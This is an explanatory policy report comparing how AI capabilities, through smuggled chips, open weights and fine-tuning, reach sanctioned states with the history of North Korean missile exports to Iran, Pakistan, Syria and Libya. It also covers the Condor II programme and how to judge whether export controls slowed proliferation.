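# How AI capabilities spread among sanctioned states, and what missile proliferation history suggests

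## Sanctioned states, and what a missile or an AI system is made from

Sanctions are restrictions that governments place on trade, finance or travel, either to change another government's conduct or to keep dangerous goods out of its hands. An export control is a narrower rule that requires a seller to get a government licence before listed goods, software or technology leave the country. For decades supplier states have used both against proliferation, the spread of a weapon or weapon-related technology to states that did not have it. They worried most about nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Since 2022 the United States has also applied both to artificial intelligence, especially the chips that train and run AI models.

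North Korea and Iran have traded missiles and missile technology since the 1980s. Today they and Russia have little lawful access to advanced chips, and AI reaches them through smuggled hardware, trained models that anyone can download, and people with the skill to use both.

### Who is under sanctions at the end of 2026

North Korea, Iran and Russia all face broad trade, arms or financial restrictions, and they supply one another with weapons or military help. Cuba is also under a comprehensive US embargo but has no comparable missile programme. The controls on China are narrower and cover particular technologies.

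| State | United Nations | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Sanctions since 2006 | Near-total ban on dealings | Sanctions, including on those who aid its weapons programmes |
| Iran | Six resolutions back in force since September 2025; Russia and China dispute this | Near-total ban on dealings | Sanctions reimposed in 2025 |
| Russia | None; Russia holds a veto | Asset freezes and export controls | Arms embargo, asset freezes, export bans that cover advanced chips and software |
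| China | None; China holds a veto | Licences for advanced AI chips; sanctions on individual firms | Measures on individual firms |

North Korea kept developing missiles under sanctions. Its intercontinental missile test of 31 October 2024 was the eleventh since the government announced a five-year military plan in 2021, according to the US Treasury's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment*, which covers how weapons programmes raise and move money. Much of North Korea's money comes from abroad. Its hackers have stolen billions of dollars in digital assets, and its IT workers draw salaries from foreign companies under forged or stolen identities. The UN panel of experts that tracked breaches of the sanctions ended after Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024.

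Under the nuclear deal of 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, included a procedure that diplomats call snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief. Permanent members can normally veto sanctions, but here a veto could only block relief. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process on 28 August 2025, the Council rejected continued relief, and six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 came back into force on the evening of 27 September, New York time. These resolutions oblige UN members to freeze the assets of people and companies involved in Iran's nuclear and missile work.

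Russia and China argue that all UN measures on Iran had already ended under the deal. The resolutions also brought back a panel of experts on Iran, but the Council never agreed on its members, and on 17 September 2026 the two states vetoed an extension of its mandate. Eleven members voted in favour (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Two weeks later the United States was pressing for a new monitoring body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). The European states and the United States hold that the sanctions bind every UN member, but Russia and China, both permanent members of the Council, treat them as void.

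US sanctions do not depend on that dispute. Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) classes the US sanctions on Iran and North Korea as comprehensive, which means that Americans may have almost no dealings with either country. During 2025 the US Treasury blocked nearly a thousand people, companies, ships and aircraft tied to Iran, around half of all its new listings. War followed on 28 February 2026, when the US and Israel struck Iran. A memorandum in June gave Iran a 60-day reprieve from US sanctions, which Shalal and Gardner (2026), in *Analysis-Undoing the 'tangled nest' of Iran sanctions won't be easy or quick*, estimated was worth billions of dollars to Tehran. The reprieve ended without a settlement. By the autumn a US military blockade was obstructing Iranian oil shipments, and on 23 November the Treasury sanctioned dozens more people and entities, as Shalal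 (2026) reported in *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*. The same day, Treasury analysts identified nearly $15 billion of financial activity between January 2025 and August 2026 that may be linked to Iran's hidden banking channels.

The European Union has imposed the broadest sanctions on Russia. The Council of the EU's *Sanctions against Russia explained* lists export bans on advanced semiconductors, electronic components and software, along with much of what the oil and aviation industries need. Tighter rules on dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, apply to a list of companies that support Russia's arms industry. The EU's twentieth sanctions package added 60 names to that list on 23 April 2026, and the Council was still adding banks, refineries and oil companies to its other lists in November. The US moved more slowly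 in 2025 while President Trump sought a peace deal, then in October froze the assets of Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil producers. Under a standing Treasury rule, such a freeze also covers any company that is at least half owned by blocked parties, even if the company itself is not listed.

### Why China appears mostly as a supplier

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China, though the terms have changed several times. China can still lawfully buy most ordinary electronics, machine tools and chemicals, and Chinese factories make many of these goods themselves. Traders in China can therefore obtain goods that their customers in Tehran, Moscow or Pyongyang cannot, and Chinese banks and Hong Kong shell companies can handle the payments.

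The US has documented many cases of such trade. In April 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a network of 12 people and companies for shipping missile-propellant ingredients to Iran. The Chinese shipping line that carried the cargo had been on a US sanctions list since 2019. In January 2025 the US sanctioned more than 150 people and companies that it accused of sustaining Russia's war, including suppliers in China of dual-use goods worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In September 2026 it sanctioned a representative of Iran's defence ministry in Beijing. *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (Shalal, 2026) reports that the Treasury accused him of arranging purchases of finished weapons as well as components.

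All of this evidence comes from one side. A sanctions listing is an accusation by a government, and an indictment is an allegation until a court decides. The US Treasury also refers to "Chinese individuals and entities", which leaves open how much of their activity the government in Beijing ordered, tolerated or failed to notice. China also buys AI chips, and it has reason to get the most advanced ones through the same kind of middlemen that Iran uses.

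### The parts of a missile programme

A state that wants missiles can buy them finished, with launchers and perhaps a training crew. This is the quickest way, but it leaves the buyer most dependent on the seller, who has to provide spare parts and replacements. In production transfer, the supplier instead provides the equipment, parts and training to make the missiles. Many deals fall between these two, such as kits for local assembly.

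To build its own missiles, a state needs propellant chemicals, strong light metals or composites for the body, heat-resistant coatings, valves, and gyroscopes and accelerometers to keep the missile on course. It also needs machines that form motor casings to fine tolerances, mixers that blend propellant without leaving air bubbles or causing an explosion, and instruments to check the results. Engineers who can put these together need drawings and specifications, and they must test engines on a stand and later whole missiles in flight. Satellites can detect launches and often test stands, so outsiders can date some of a programme's steps.

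Parts are the hardest of these inputs to police because many have innocent uses. US prosecutors allege that an Iran-based businessman used a front company to mislead American firms and officials about who would receive certain navigation systems. They also allege that Iran's Revolutionary Guard put the systems into attack drones, one of which killed three US service members in January 2024.

### The parts of an AI capability

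A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program finds these weights by feeding the model enormous quantities of text, images or other data, measuring its errors, and adjusting the weights a little each time to reduce them. Running the model, called inference, means putting a new question or image through the finished weights to get an answer. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download that file.

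Training a model takes vastly more compute (chips and computing time) than running it. By a common approximation, training takes about 6 × N × T operations, where N is the number of weights and T is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Running the model takes about 2 × N operations per token. Training a model of 70 billion weights, far from the largest of 2026, on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A strong AI chip of 2023 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 500 years to do this, so a developer would use some 6,000 of them for a month. A thousand-token answer from the finished model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, which is less than a second's arithmetic for one such chip, though moving data through memory makes it slower in practice.

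An AI model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 140-gigabyte file that fits on a portable drive. Engineers can shrink the file to a quarter of that size by rounding the weights, with some loss of quality.

Fine-tuning, which comes between training and running, is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to suit it to a task, such as reading military radio traffic or recognising vehicles from the air. By the same formula, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes about 29 hours of one chip's time, although a model of this size would need several chips at once to hold it in memory. A state with a few dozen good chips and somebody else's weights can therefore do much that it could never do if it had to train a model from scratch. A chip shortage most constrains those who train large models, and constrains those who adapt or run them much less, unless they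 need to serve many users. This is the main reason to consider the parts separately when asking what chip controls can achieve.

Some ways of getting a capability don't require the original weights. A user can send questions over the internet to a model on someone else's computers. A developer can also train a weaker model on a strong model's answers, which is called distillation.

The remaining ingredients are data and skill. General text is abundant, but only a few armed forces may have sonar recordings or pictures of a particular enemy's tanks. Developers need skill to choose a model, clean data and fine-tune the model. They also need it for deployment, which means connecting the model to cameras, databases or weapons and finding out where it fails before an enemy does.

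### Knowledge that travels badly

Sociologists of science distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge, and the distinction matters for both missiles and AI models. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and so store, copy and send in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can; people acquire it by practice or from someone who already has it. These definitions come from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, and Carrigan (2007) applied them to nuclear programmes in *Learning to build the bomb*.

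Carrigan's example is Iran's uranium centrifuges, which spin at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. Iran had the materials and plenty of information, yet many centrifuges lost their balance and broke apart. Engineers found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving enough sweat and skin to wreck a rotor. Fabric gloves solved the problem. The story rests on a television interview with the head of Iran's atomic agency. Carrigan estimates that Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably weeks of work. In this case, the lack of tacit knowledge caused a delay that patient engineers could overcome by themselves.

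Carrigan also found that successful nuclear programmes acquired such skill by sending their own students and engineers to foreign laboratories, often under the heading of civilian energy, and bringing them home. They almost never relied on recruited foreigners. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, and Russia was training hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites as late as 2003. In the 1990s, Western governments worried about Soviet scientists leaving Russia and paid little attention to who was coming in. Her cases are few and all nuclear, so the pattern may not hold for AI, where people learn a good deal from public code and online courses. But it is a reason to look at people as well as goods.

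### How to tell whether a control slowed anything

Comparing a shipment of missiles with a transfer of model weights requires knowing, for each, what moved, who supplied it, and what the supplier got in return. Suppliers often receive goods or services instead of money. For example, Iran has sent Russia drones, and the US Treasury reports that Moscow has offered military and technical help in exchange.

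The next measure is how long a transfer takes. It runs from the arrival of the first goods, files or instructors, since a contract may precede delivery by years, until the recipient can use what it received for its purpose without the supplier's staff on hand. For a missile factory, that end point might be the first successful flight of a locally made missile, and for an AI model, regular use in real operations. A parade or a press release is weak evidence of either. Because secrecy hides many first deliveries, the estimates are usually ranges.

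Another question is which control, if any, was used. It may have been an ordinary export licence; a catch-all control, which covers unlisted goods when the seller knows or suspects a dangerous use or user; interdiction, which is the stopping or seizure of a shipment on its way; a frozen bank account; or diplomatic pressure on the supplier. Many transfers get past all of these by diversion, in which goods are lawfully exported to a permitted buyer, who passes them on to a forbidden one.

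A control slowed a programme if, compared with what would have happened without it, the programme took longer, cost more, stayed smaller, or ended. A control can have one of these effects without the others. North Korea's overseas bankers worked in 14 countries in 2016 and in four by 2024, because host governments enforced sanctions and Pyongyang withdrew staff. By late 2025 the only known ones were in China and Russia. Enforcement made the network smaller and more dependent on those two countries, but bankers there still handled transactions worth hundreds of millions of dollars between 2023 and mid-2024.

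A mistake that is harder to avoid is crediting a control with a fall in demand. Purchases can drop because the buyer has run out of money, changed its plans or fallen from power. The US Treasury's 2024 survey covered Syria's illicit weapons procurement, but the 2026 edition no longer counts the Assad regime as a threat because the regime collapsed in December 2024. Purchases also drop when a state has learned to make the goods itself, in which case falling imports are a sign that proliferation has succeeded.

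Prices help show whether a control is restricting supply or demand has fallen. If supply is restricted, buyers who still want the goods pay more, accept worse substitutes, or try longer routes through more middlemen. If demand has fallen, volume drops while the price stays flat or falls, and buyers don't look for other sellers. Black-market price data are patchy, and barely exist for missiles, so the next best evidence is whether a buyer, once refused, looked elsewhere, began building at home, or dropped the project.

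## North Korea's missile sales to Iran, Pakistan, Syria and Libya

Between 1987 and 2009, North Korea delivered more ballistic missiles to developing countries than any other state did. Most descended from the Scud-B, a liquid-fuelled Soviet missile that carries a one-tonne warhead about 300 km. The Soviet Union would not sell the Scud-B to North Korea, so North Korea got its first ones from Egypt.

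### From Egyptian samples to a North Korean Scud

North Korea had first sought missiles from China. In April 1975 its leader, Kim Il-sung, visited Beijing, and his defence minister asked for short-range ballistic missiles. China had none but began designing one, the DF-61, with an export version meant to fly 600 km, far enough to reach all of South Korea. The project ended in 1978 when its sponsor in the Chinese military lost his post. North Korea could still send students to China to learn how to design and build rocket engines and missile bodies, according to 38 North's *Master Proliferator or Simple Front Company?* (2010).

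Egypt broke with Moscow in the 1970s and lost Soviet help with its weapons. It also had reason to be grateful for North Korean support in the 1973 war against Israel. Joseph Bermudez's *A History of Ballistic Missile Development in the DPRK* (1999) is the most detailed account of the programme, though much of it comes from interviews with people he does not name. Bermudez thinks Egypt's Scuds reached North Korea in 1979 or 1980, possibly in exchange for North Korean arms and spare parts. Other dates run from 1976, in the Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Milestones*, to 1982 or 1983, in Wertz and Lewis's *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program* (2013, updated 2024), which puts the number of missiles at two. The first North Korean launch was in April 1984, so copying the missiles took between one and eight years, a range that matters a good deal to the argument over whether North Korea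 could have done it alone.

In Bermudez's account, the engineers used the Egyptian missiles as models and to train technicians and soldiers, but fired none of them. Meanwhile the state built or converted a factory in Pyongyang, a research site at Sanum-dong and a launch site on the north-east coast. In April and September 1984 the engineers launched six prototypes, and three failed. Bermudez supposes that these had North Korean bodies and fuel tanks but engines and guidance sets from Soviet missiles. The production model, the Hwasong-5, flew slightly farther than the Soviet one. Factories produced it slowly in 1985, then at four or five a month, and perhaps at eight to ten a month by 1987 and 1988. Bermudez knows of no further test flights of the Hwasong-5 in North Korea, so the customers did most of the firing.

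### What Iran paid

Iraq began hitting Iranian cities with Soviet Scuds in 1982, during the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988. Iran got a small first batch of Scuds from Libya in 1985 and soon used them up. That year it offered to help fund North Korea's missile programme in return for technology and an option to buy missiles. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran*, the first North Korean missiles reached Iran in July 1987, before North Korea's own army had any.

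North Korea began delivering missiles to Iran a month after the two countries signed a $500 million deal. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments* lists 90 to 100 Scuds, 12 launch vehicles and an unknown number of anti-ship missiles. Bermudez puts the price of a Hwasong, North Korea's version of the Scud, at $1.5 to $2 million, so 100 of them would have cost at most $200 million. The rest presumably paid for the other weapons and for help setting up an assembly plant in Iran. Deliveries ended in early February 1988, and over 52 days that year Iran fired about 77 of the missiles, 61 of them at Baghdad. Iran went from first delivery to heavy use in less than a year. Its crews had already fired Scuds supplied by Libya, which must have helped.

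The United Arab Emirates (UAE), by contrast, disliked the quality of the missiles it bought. In 1989 it paid $160 million for a package of artillery, ammunition and 25 Hwasong-5s, but it put the missiles into storage and still had them there in 1998.

North Korea's earnings from missile sales are uncertain, and some published figures are hard to believe. Bermudez estimates that it exported 250 missiles and related technology to Egypt, Iran, Libya and Syria from 1987 to 1992, worth $580 million, or a little under $100 million a year. A North Korean defector told a US Senate committee in 1997 that missile sales brought in about $1 billion a year. In July 2000 Pyongyang asked the United States for the same amount each year to stop exporting, and the $1 billion figure looks more like an asking price than actual income. The Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported in 2003 that North Korea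 had sold $580 million worth of missiles to the Middle East in 2001 alone, though it seems to have shipped very few complete missiles that year.

### The Nodong, the Ghauri and the Shahab-3

A Scud cannot reach Israel from Iran, or most of India's large cities from Pakistan. In 1988 North Korea began developing a bigger missile, which Western analysts call the Nodong. According to Bermudez, its designers enlarged the Scud by about half in each dimension, widening it from 0.88 to 1.32 metres and increasing its weight from 6 tonnes to about 16. It could carry 1,200 kg for 1,350 km. American satellites detected a prototype on the launch pad in May 1990 and later detected burn marks there, so the launch had probably failed. At the end of May 1993 a Nodong flew 500 km while Iranian and Pakistani observers watched.

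Pakistan's prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, visited Pyongyang in December 1993, and in 2004 she admitted that her country had obtained missile technology from North Korea after the visit. The analyst Joseph Bermudez believes that a North Korean marshal settled the terms in Pakistan in November 1995, and that Pakistan was to get 12 to 25 Nodong missiles, at least one launch vehicle and key components. Most of the goods arrived in spring 1996 at Khan Research Laboratories, which enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb. US intelligence officials later concluded that Pakistan had paid partly with equipment for North Korea's nuclear programme. On 6 April 1998 Pakistan launched the missile under the name Ghauri and called it a Pakistani design. Bermudez believes it was a Nodong built in North Korea. If so, Pakistan took two years to fire a finished missile, and that interval is not evidence of whether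 it could make one.

Iran's path was slower and is better documented. A delegation of 21 went to Pyongyang in March 1993 to discuss buying Nodongs, and the first parts or missiles reached Iran in mid to late 1994. Shipments stopped about a year later because of money and quality problems and resumed by 1997. On 22 July 1998 the Iranian version, the Shahab-3, flew for about 100 seconds before exploding. Iran bought 12 Nodong engines as late as November 1999. Its engineers then reworked the Shahab-3 into the Ghadr, which first flew in 2004 and has a range of 1,600 km. Iran therefore took about ten years from the first delivery to fly a missile it had substantially redesigned.

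Wertz and Lewis say that Russian and Chinese organisations also helped with the changes. According to 38 North's *North Korea-Iran Missile Cooperation* (2016), specialists from Russia and Ukraine who worked on Iran's programme in the late 1990s told interviewers that its cooperation with North Korea was isolated and not comprehensive. Iran kept its missile projects separate from one another, which would have made close cooperation difficult.

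### From missiles to factories

During its war with Iraq, Iran decided it had to make its own missiles, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Missile Program*. In late 1990 it ordered the Hwasong-6, a lightened Scud with a range of 500 km, and help turning a missile repair plant into a factory. North Korean advisers arrived that December, and Iranian officers went to North Korea to learn to build and launch the missiles.

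After failing to get a newer Soviet missile, Syria turned to North Korea, which began delivering the Hwasong-6 in April 1991 with Iranian funding. Bermudez estimates 60 missiles by the mid-1990s. The Wisconsin Project counts about 24 in 1991 and 1992, with more Scuds arriving through Iran. North Korea, Iran and China also helped Syria build factories near Aleppo and Hama. Syrian crews had trouble with the guidance system, and China eventually supplied replacements or upgrades. In 1999 North Korea was still sending materials, including ten tonnes of aluminium powder bought in China.

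Libya helped finance the Syrian and Iranian programmes, and also bought parts for its old Soviet Scuds and for a missile project of its own. In June 1999 Indian officials stopped a North Korean ship, the *Kuwolsan*, which US intelligence believed was on its way to Libya. The cargo was declared as water-refining equipment, but one Indian official called it "an entire assembly line". It included sheet metal for rocket bodies, nose-cone tips, machine tools, instruments for calibrating parts and testing complete missiles, and engineers' drawings.

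Sales like these reduced the demand for finished missiles. 38 North's *North Korea's Shrinking Role in the Global Missile Market* reports that five of the seven countries that had bought complete missiles from North Korea (Iran, Syria, Egypt, Libya and Pakistan) mostly moved on to buying factories and the parts to supply them. The other two, the UAE and Yemen, did not. Pakistan's Khan Research Laboratories was offering its own version of the Nodong for sale as early as 1999, and Iran later marketed at least one missile too. But US intelligence judged in 2011 that Iran almost certainly still got key components from North Korea and others.

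### How Pollack counted the deliveries

Joshua Pollack's *Ballistic Trajectory* (2011) calculates how many complete missiles North Korea shipped each year, a number no government publishes. It uses the Congressional Research Service's annual reports on arms deliveries to developing countries, which were based on unclassified official data and, from 1992, defined "surface-to-surface missile" consistently. The reports did not name North Korea, but grouped sellers into the United States, Russia, China, major Western European states, other European states and all others. Only Russia, China and "all others" had missile deliveries, and from 1987 North Korea appears to have been the only missile exporter in that last group. Pollack left out 1984 to 1986 because the group might have included other missile sellers in those years.

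The reports gave totals for four-year periods, mostly rounded to the nearest ten. A new report came out every year, so the periods overlapped, and Pollack could usually find the year of a delivery by comparing successive reports. For example, the total for 2002 to 2005 minus the total for 2001 to 2004 equals the deliveries of 2005 minus those of 2001, so anyone who knows the 2001 figure can work out the 2005 figure. Because of the rounding, each difference can be off by as many as ten missiles, which is a serious error for a quiet year in the late 1990s but a trivial one for the boom of the late 1980s.

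Pollack found that suppliers delivered about 1,200 missiles to the developing world from 1987 to 2009, more than 40 percent of them from North Korea. Nearly 90 percent of all the deliveries, and more than 80 percent of North Korea's, took place between 1987 and 1993. After 1993, North Korea supplied almost two thirds of the much smaller trade that remained. *Procurement* (2011), an article on the military news site StrategyPage, gives matching figures: 420 North Korean missiles from 1987 to 1993, about 30 in the rest of the 1990s and about 60 in the following decade. It appeared in the same month as Pollack's article and may draw on the same data, so it is weak confirmation.

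Other estimates of the boom years vary widely. Gerardi and Plotts (1994) estimated that North Korea might have sent as many as 320 Hwasong-6s to Iran and Syria alone, far more than Bermudez's figures allow. Sales collapsed after the boom on either count. Even with Bermudez's 250 missiles for the early period and StrategyPage's 90 for everything after 1993, the early period accounts for nearly three quarters of the total. The series ends in 2009, and the counts for its last few years are provisional.

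### Why the orders stopped

Pollack found that the largest fall in missile shipments came in 1994, almost a decade before the Proliferation Security Initiative, a programme of ship searches, began in 2003. He found no meaningful change in the pattern after 2003. His dates rule out the Danish ambassador in Washington's claim in May 2005, endorsed by the US State Department, that shipments had fallen significantly during the initiative's lifetime.

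One explanation for the drop in North Korea's missile deliveries after 1993 is that its customers needed or wanted fewer missiles. Iran and Pakistan learned to make their own and stopped needing whole ones. The UAE and Yemen had bought a few dozen at most, for prestige or deterrence, and wanted more only to replace old stock. Yemen's foreign minister told an interviewer in 2002 that his country had no plans to buy again. The 1991 Gulf War had also made ballistic missiles look like poor value. Iraq fired them at Israel, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Qatar and still lost, while Western aircraft, cruise missiles and missile defences impressed armies across the region. Deliveries follow contracts by up to two years, so a loss of interest in 1991 would explain a drop after 1993. The figures for the Middle East include no deliveries of complete North Korean missiles from 1994 to 1998.

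Two other observations fit falling demand better than restricted supply. Bermudez estimates that North Korea kept making four or five Hwasong-6s a month until the late 1990s, so it had missiles to sell. Seizures of parts and materials also peaked between 1996 and 2000, when sales of whole missiles were lowest. If other governments had cut North Korea off from trade, it would not have been shipping so many parts. Price data would settle the question, but very little exists.

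Pollack lists American pressure as a third reason buyers lost interest. The 38 North account gives it more weight in the later years. In 2001 Pakistan's ruler removed A. Q. Khan from the laboratory that dealt with North Korea, in late 2002 Yemen promised Washington it would stop buying, and in 2003 Libya agreed to give up its missile programme. The Asan Institute's *North Korea's Missile Supply Relationship with Iran and Syria* also attributes the changes in the trade partly to attempts to curb it.

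These cases came about eight years after sales of complete missiles collapsed in 1994, so they cannot explain that collapse, though they can help explain why the trade in parts shrank after 2000. The obvious candidate for earlier pressure is the US sanctions imposed in 1992 on two North Korean trading firms, but one of them, Changgwang, went on to supply both Iran and Pakistan in the mid-1990s. NTI notes that Israel reportedly offered North Korea compensation for ending its missile sales in the Middle East, and the United States held five rounds of missile talks with North Korea between 1996 and 2000. Neither effort produced an agreement on exports.

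Restraint by the other suppliers had a narrower effect. Pollack accepts that the Missile Technology Control Regime and China's parallel promises kept longer-range and more advanced missiles off the market, which left buyers with North Korea's hard-to-handle liquid-fuelled ones. Iraq, the clearest case of unmet demand, tried from 1999 to 2002 to get missile technology from North Korea and newer missiles from Russia, but got neither.

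The evidence that sales declined is weaker for missile parts than for whole missiles. Pollack acknowledges that seizures are not a random sample, because governments looked harder for North Korean cargo as time went on. He argues that the missile trade must still have shrunk, because seizures of missile goods fell while seizures of tank parts, rockets and other arms rose. But missile parts such as gyroscopes, unlike tanks, fit in an aircraft hold, so some of the fall after 2000 may be a switch from ships to aircraft. The Wisconsin Project lists a series of flights in December 2006 and January 2007 that apparently carried steering vanes for solid-fuelled missiles from North Korea to Iran, and a 2011 UN report described suspected shipments of banned missile goods on ordinary Air Koryo and Iran Air flights.

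### Did North Korea build them alone?

Two German rocket engineers, Robert Schmucker and Markus Schiller, have argued for years that North Korea copied very little on its own. In a 2010 paper they pointed out that every other country with missiles had help from experienced foreigners. China had Russian help, Pakistan had Chinese and French help, and even the United States and the Soviet Union took in Germans after 1945. They argued that North Korea's missiles came from Russia or were developed with foreign support, perhaps without the Russian government's knowledge. In his 2012 RAND study, *Characterizing the North Korean nuclear missile threat*, Schiller tested five hypotheses against the available data and questioned whether North Korea had made a thousand missiles itself.

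The small number of tests is central to his case. Engineers who copy a missile have to guess at alloys, tolerances and the reasons behind each part, and they find out what they got wrong by flying it. Iraq flew its modified Scud ten times over about two years before using it on Tehran, though it was only altering a missile it already owned. North Korea flew six Hwasong-5 prototypes and two Nodongs, one of which failed, before it took orders. Elleman and Werk (2016), in *Can a North Korean ICBM Be Prevented?*, give examples of copying by other countries. The Soviet Union had the drawings of the German V-2, the production equipment and many of the German engineers, but needed five years to produce an inferior copy. China took more than five years to copy two Soviet missiles. Iraq had 50 to 100 Soviet air-defence missile engines to take apart and largely failed to reproduce them.

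The missiles' appearance also suggests a Soviet origin. In photographs, the Scuds that a Spanish warship found on their way to Yemen in 2002 look identical to Soviet ones. The nuclear version of the Soviet Scud-B was about 20 cm longer than the conventional one, with the extra length at the base of the warhead. The Nodong has the same feature, although North Korea never owned the nuclear version. Designers who were simply enlarging the conventional missile would have had no reason to add it. On 5 September 2016 North Korea fired three missiles within a minute, and each flew about 1,000 km in the type's first public launch. Schiller and Schmucker (2016) saw strong signs that this missile was also part of a massive transfer of Soviet technology in the 1990s.

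Bermudez rejects a Soviet role in the first copy. He found no evidence of Soviet components or staff, and relations between Moscow and Pyongyang were poor until May 1984, a month after the first launch. Arms Control Wonk's *Schmucker and Schiller on Nork Missiles* (2010) quotes an unnamed senior CIA official who warned against underrating North Korean engineers. Wertz and Lewis add that North Korean missiles often differ from the Soviet originals in important ways, and that the state spent heavily on imported machine tools. North Korea also accepts weapons that other armies would not. It apparently put the Musudan, a missile derived from a Soviet submarine weapon, into service years before flying it, and only one of the 2016 launches seems to have succeeded.

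Customers' complaints are some evidence that North Korea sold locally made copies. The UAE disliked its missiles, Syria could not get the guidance to work, and Iran had quality problems with the Nodong. These complaints are hard to reconcile with Schiller's finding that the North Korean Scuds perform exactly like Russian ones. However, the complaints come largely from Bermudez's anonymous sources, and the Scuds that North Korea sold may not all have had the same origin.

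The two sides disagree less about the Nodong than they seem to. Bermudez himself says that Russian engineers from the Makeyev design bureau, which developed Soviet submarine missiles, helped enlarge the engine, and that specialists also came from Ukraine and China. In October 1992 Russian authorities stopped a group of technical staff, some of them from Makeyev, who were about to fly to North Korea. Russian press reports from that period, collected in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies chronology, mention at least 60 specialists. A Nodong was already on the launch pad in May 1990, so if Makeyev engineers designed it, others must have gone to North Korea before then.

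The dispute has carried over to newer missiles. In 2017 North Korea flew long-range missiles with an engine of Soviet design. Elleman thought it far more likely that the engines were imported, while a US official said North Korea could make them itself. Schiller's *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program* (2019) argued that outside help may have resumed after a pause in the 2000s. NTI's *North Korea Missile Overview* describes the programme as now almost completely indigenous. Theodore Postol, an American missile specialist, takes a position between the two. He says Russians set up the rocket establishment, and North Koreans who learned from them now do original work.

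### What a design is worth without the people

If Bermudez is right about the first Scud, a handful of sample missiles, some students trained in China and a government that tolerated failures were enough to reproduce a 1950s design within a few years. Refusing to supply such a state with finished missiles would delay it only briefly once a single friendly country had provided a few. If Schiller is right, the samples were close to useless alone, and it was more useful to stop Russian engineers at the airport in Moscow. Unlike the successful nuclear programmes that Carrigan studied, North Korea hired foreigners as well as training its own people abroad. On Postol's reading, those foreigners mattered most at the start, because the people they taught kept the knowledge.

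There is little dispute that Egypt had the documents. According to Bermudez, by the time the Hwasong-5 went into production, North Korea had given Egypt all the paperwork needed to make the missile itself, in return for the Scuds and the help of Egyptian engineers. Yet Egypt was still importing components from North Korea in the 1990s, and in July 1999 it received special steel through a Chinese company in Hong Kong. The two countries also exchanged technicians throughout. Pollack classed Egypt, like Syria, as a country still on the way to making its own missiles. Egypt still depended on its supplier some fifteen years after getting a complete set of plans, though it may not have wanted a full production line.

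## The Condor II missile and the Missile Technology Control Regime

Egypt's second missile project of the 1980s was more ambitious than its Scud work with North Korea. Egypt, Argentina and Iraq tried to build the Condor II, a two-stage missile with a payload of about 500 kg and an estimated range of 750 to 1,200 km. It was designed to burn solid fuel loaded at the factory, so its crew would not have to pump in liquids before launch and an enemy would have less time to find and hit it. Robert Walpole, a US intelligence official who had followed the project, told the Senate in 1999 that a finished Condor would have made North Korea's missiles "look like toys". The three countries never finished one. Newspapers in Argentina and Brazil reported a test flight in 1989, but an Argentine air force officer later denied it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq*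 (1993) also reported that the missile never flew.

### Who supplied what

Most of the dated details here come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Argentina Missile Chronology* (2010), which draws on declassified US documents, press reports and Argentine books of uneven reliability. In 1979, Argentina's air force hired the West German company Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm (MBB) to produce a smaller rocket, the Condor I, through a Swiss group called Consen. Three years later Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain. A French embargo had left it short of anti-ship missiles, and according to *Missile Programs*, a survey by the Federation of American Scientists, the ruling generals wanted a missile that would restore military pride and earn money abroad.

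In October 1984 an Egyptian delegation that also acted for Iraq signed an agreement in Buenos Aires for a $3.2 billion project. Egypt and Iraq were each to receive 200 missiles and the factories to make more. The journalist Alan Friedman later used an internal Consen document and intelligence sources to work out which company was to do what. Together with the other accounts, his list gives this division of labour:

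| Partner or company | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Iraq | Most of the money |
| Egypt | Some money, technicians, secret buying in the United States |
| Argentina | A factory, air force engineers, solid-fuel motors |
| MBB (West Germany) | Design, guidance, general missile know-how |
| SNIA-BPD (Italy, owned by Fiat) | Rocket motors and solid fuel |
| Sagem (France) | Inertial navigation |
| MAN (West Germany) | Mobile launchers |
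| Consen (Switzerland) | Management and purchasing through a web of small firms |

Argentina spent about $300 million on a factory of 45 buildings, many of them underground, at Falda del Carmen in the hills near Córdoba. When it was ready in early 1986, 150 scientists from Germany, France and Italy came to work there. Oscar Camilión, Argentina's defence minister in 1993, called the technology "fundamentally German". His government admitted sending Egypt 14 of the 48 rocket motors it had promised. UN inspectors later found two of the motors in Iraq, along with three plants identical to those at Falda del Carmen.

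Michael Hardin, a former CIA analyst, said in 2000 that the Condor II's engineers first planned a liquid-fuelled second stage based on an upper stage of Europe's Ariane space rocket, then designed a solid one as well. A liquid engine can be shut off by closing its valves, but a solid motor burns until its fuel is gone, so a missile that must stop accelerating at an exact speed needs another way to cut off the thrust. The partners would have had to invent or buy that mechanism and test it in flight, adding considerable time and cost.

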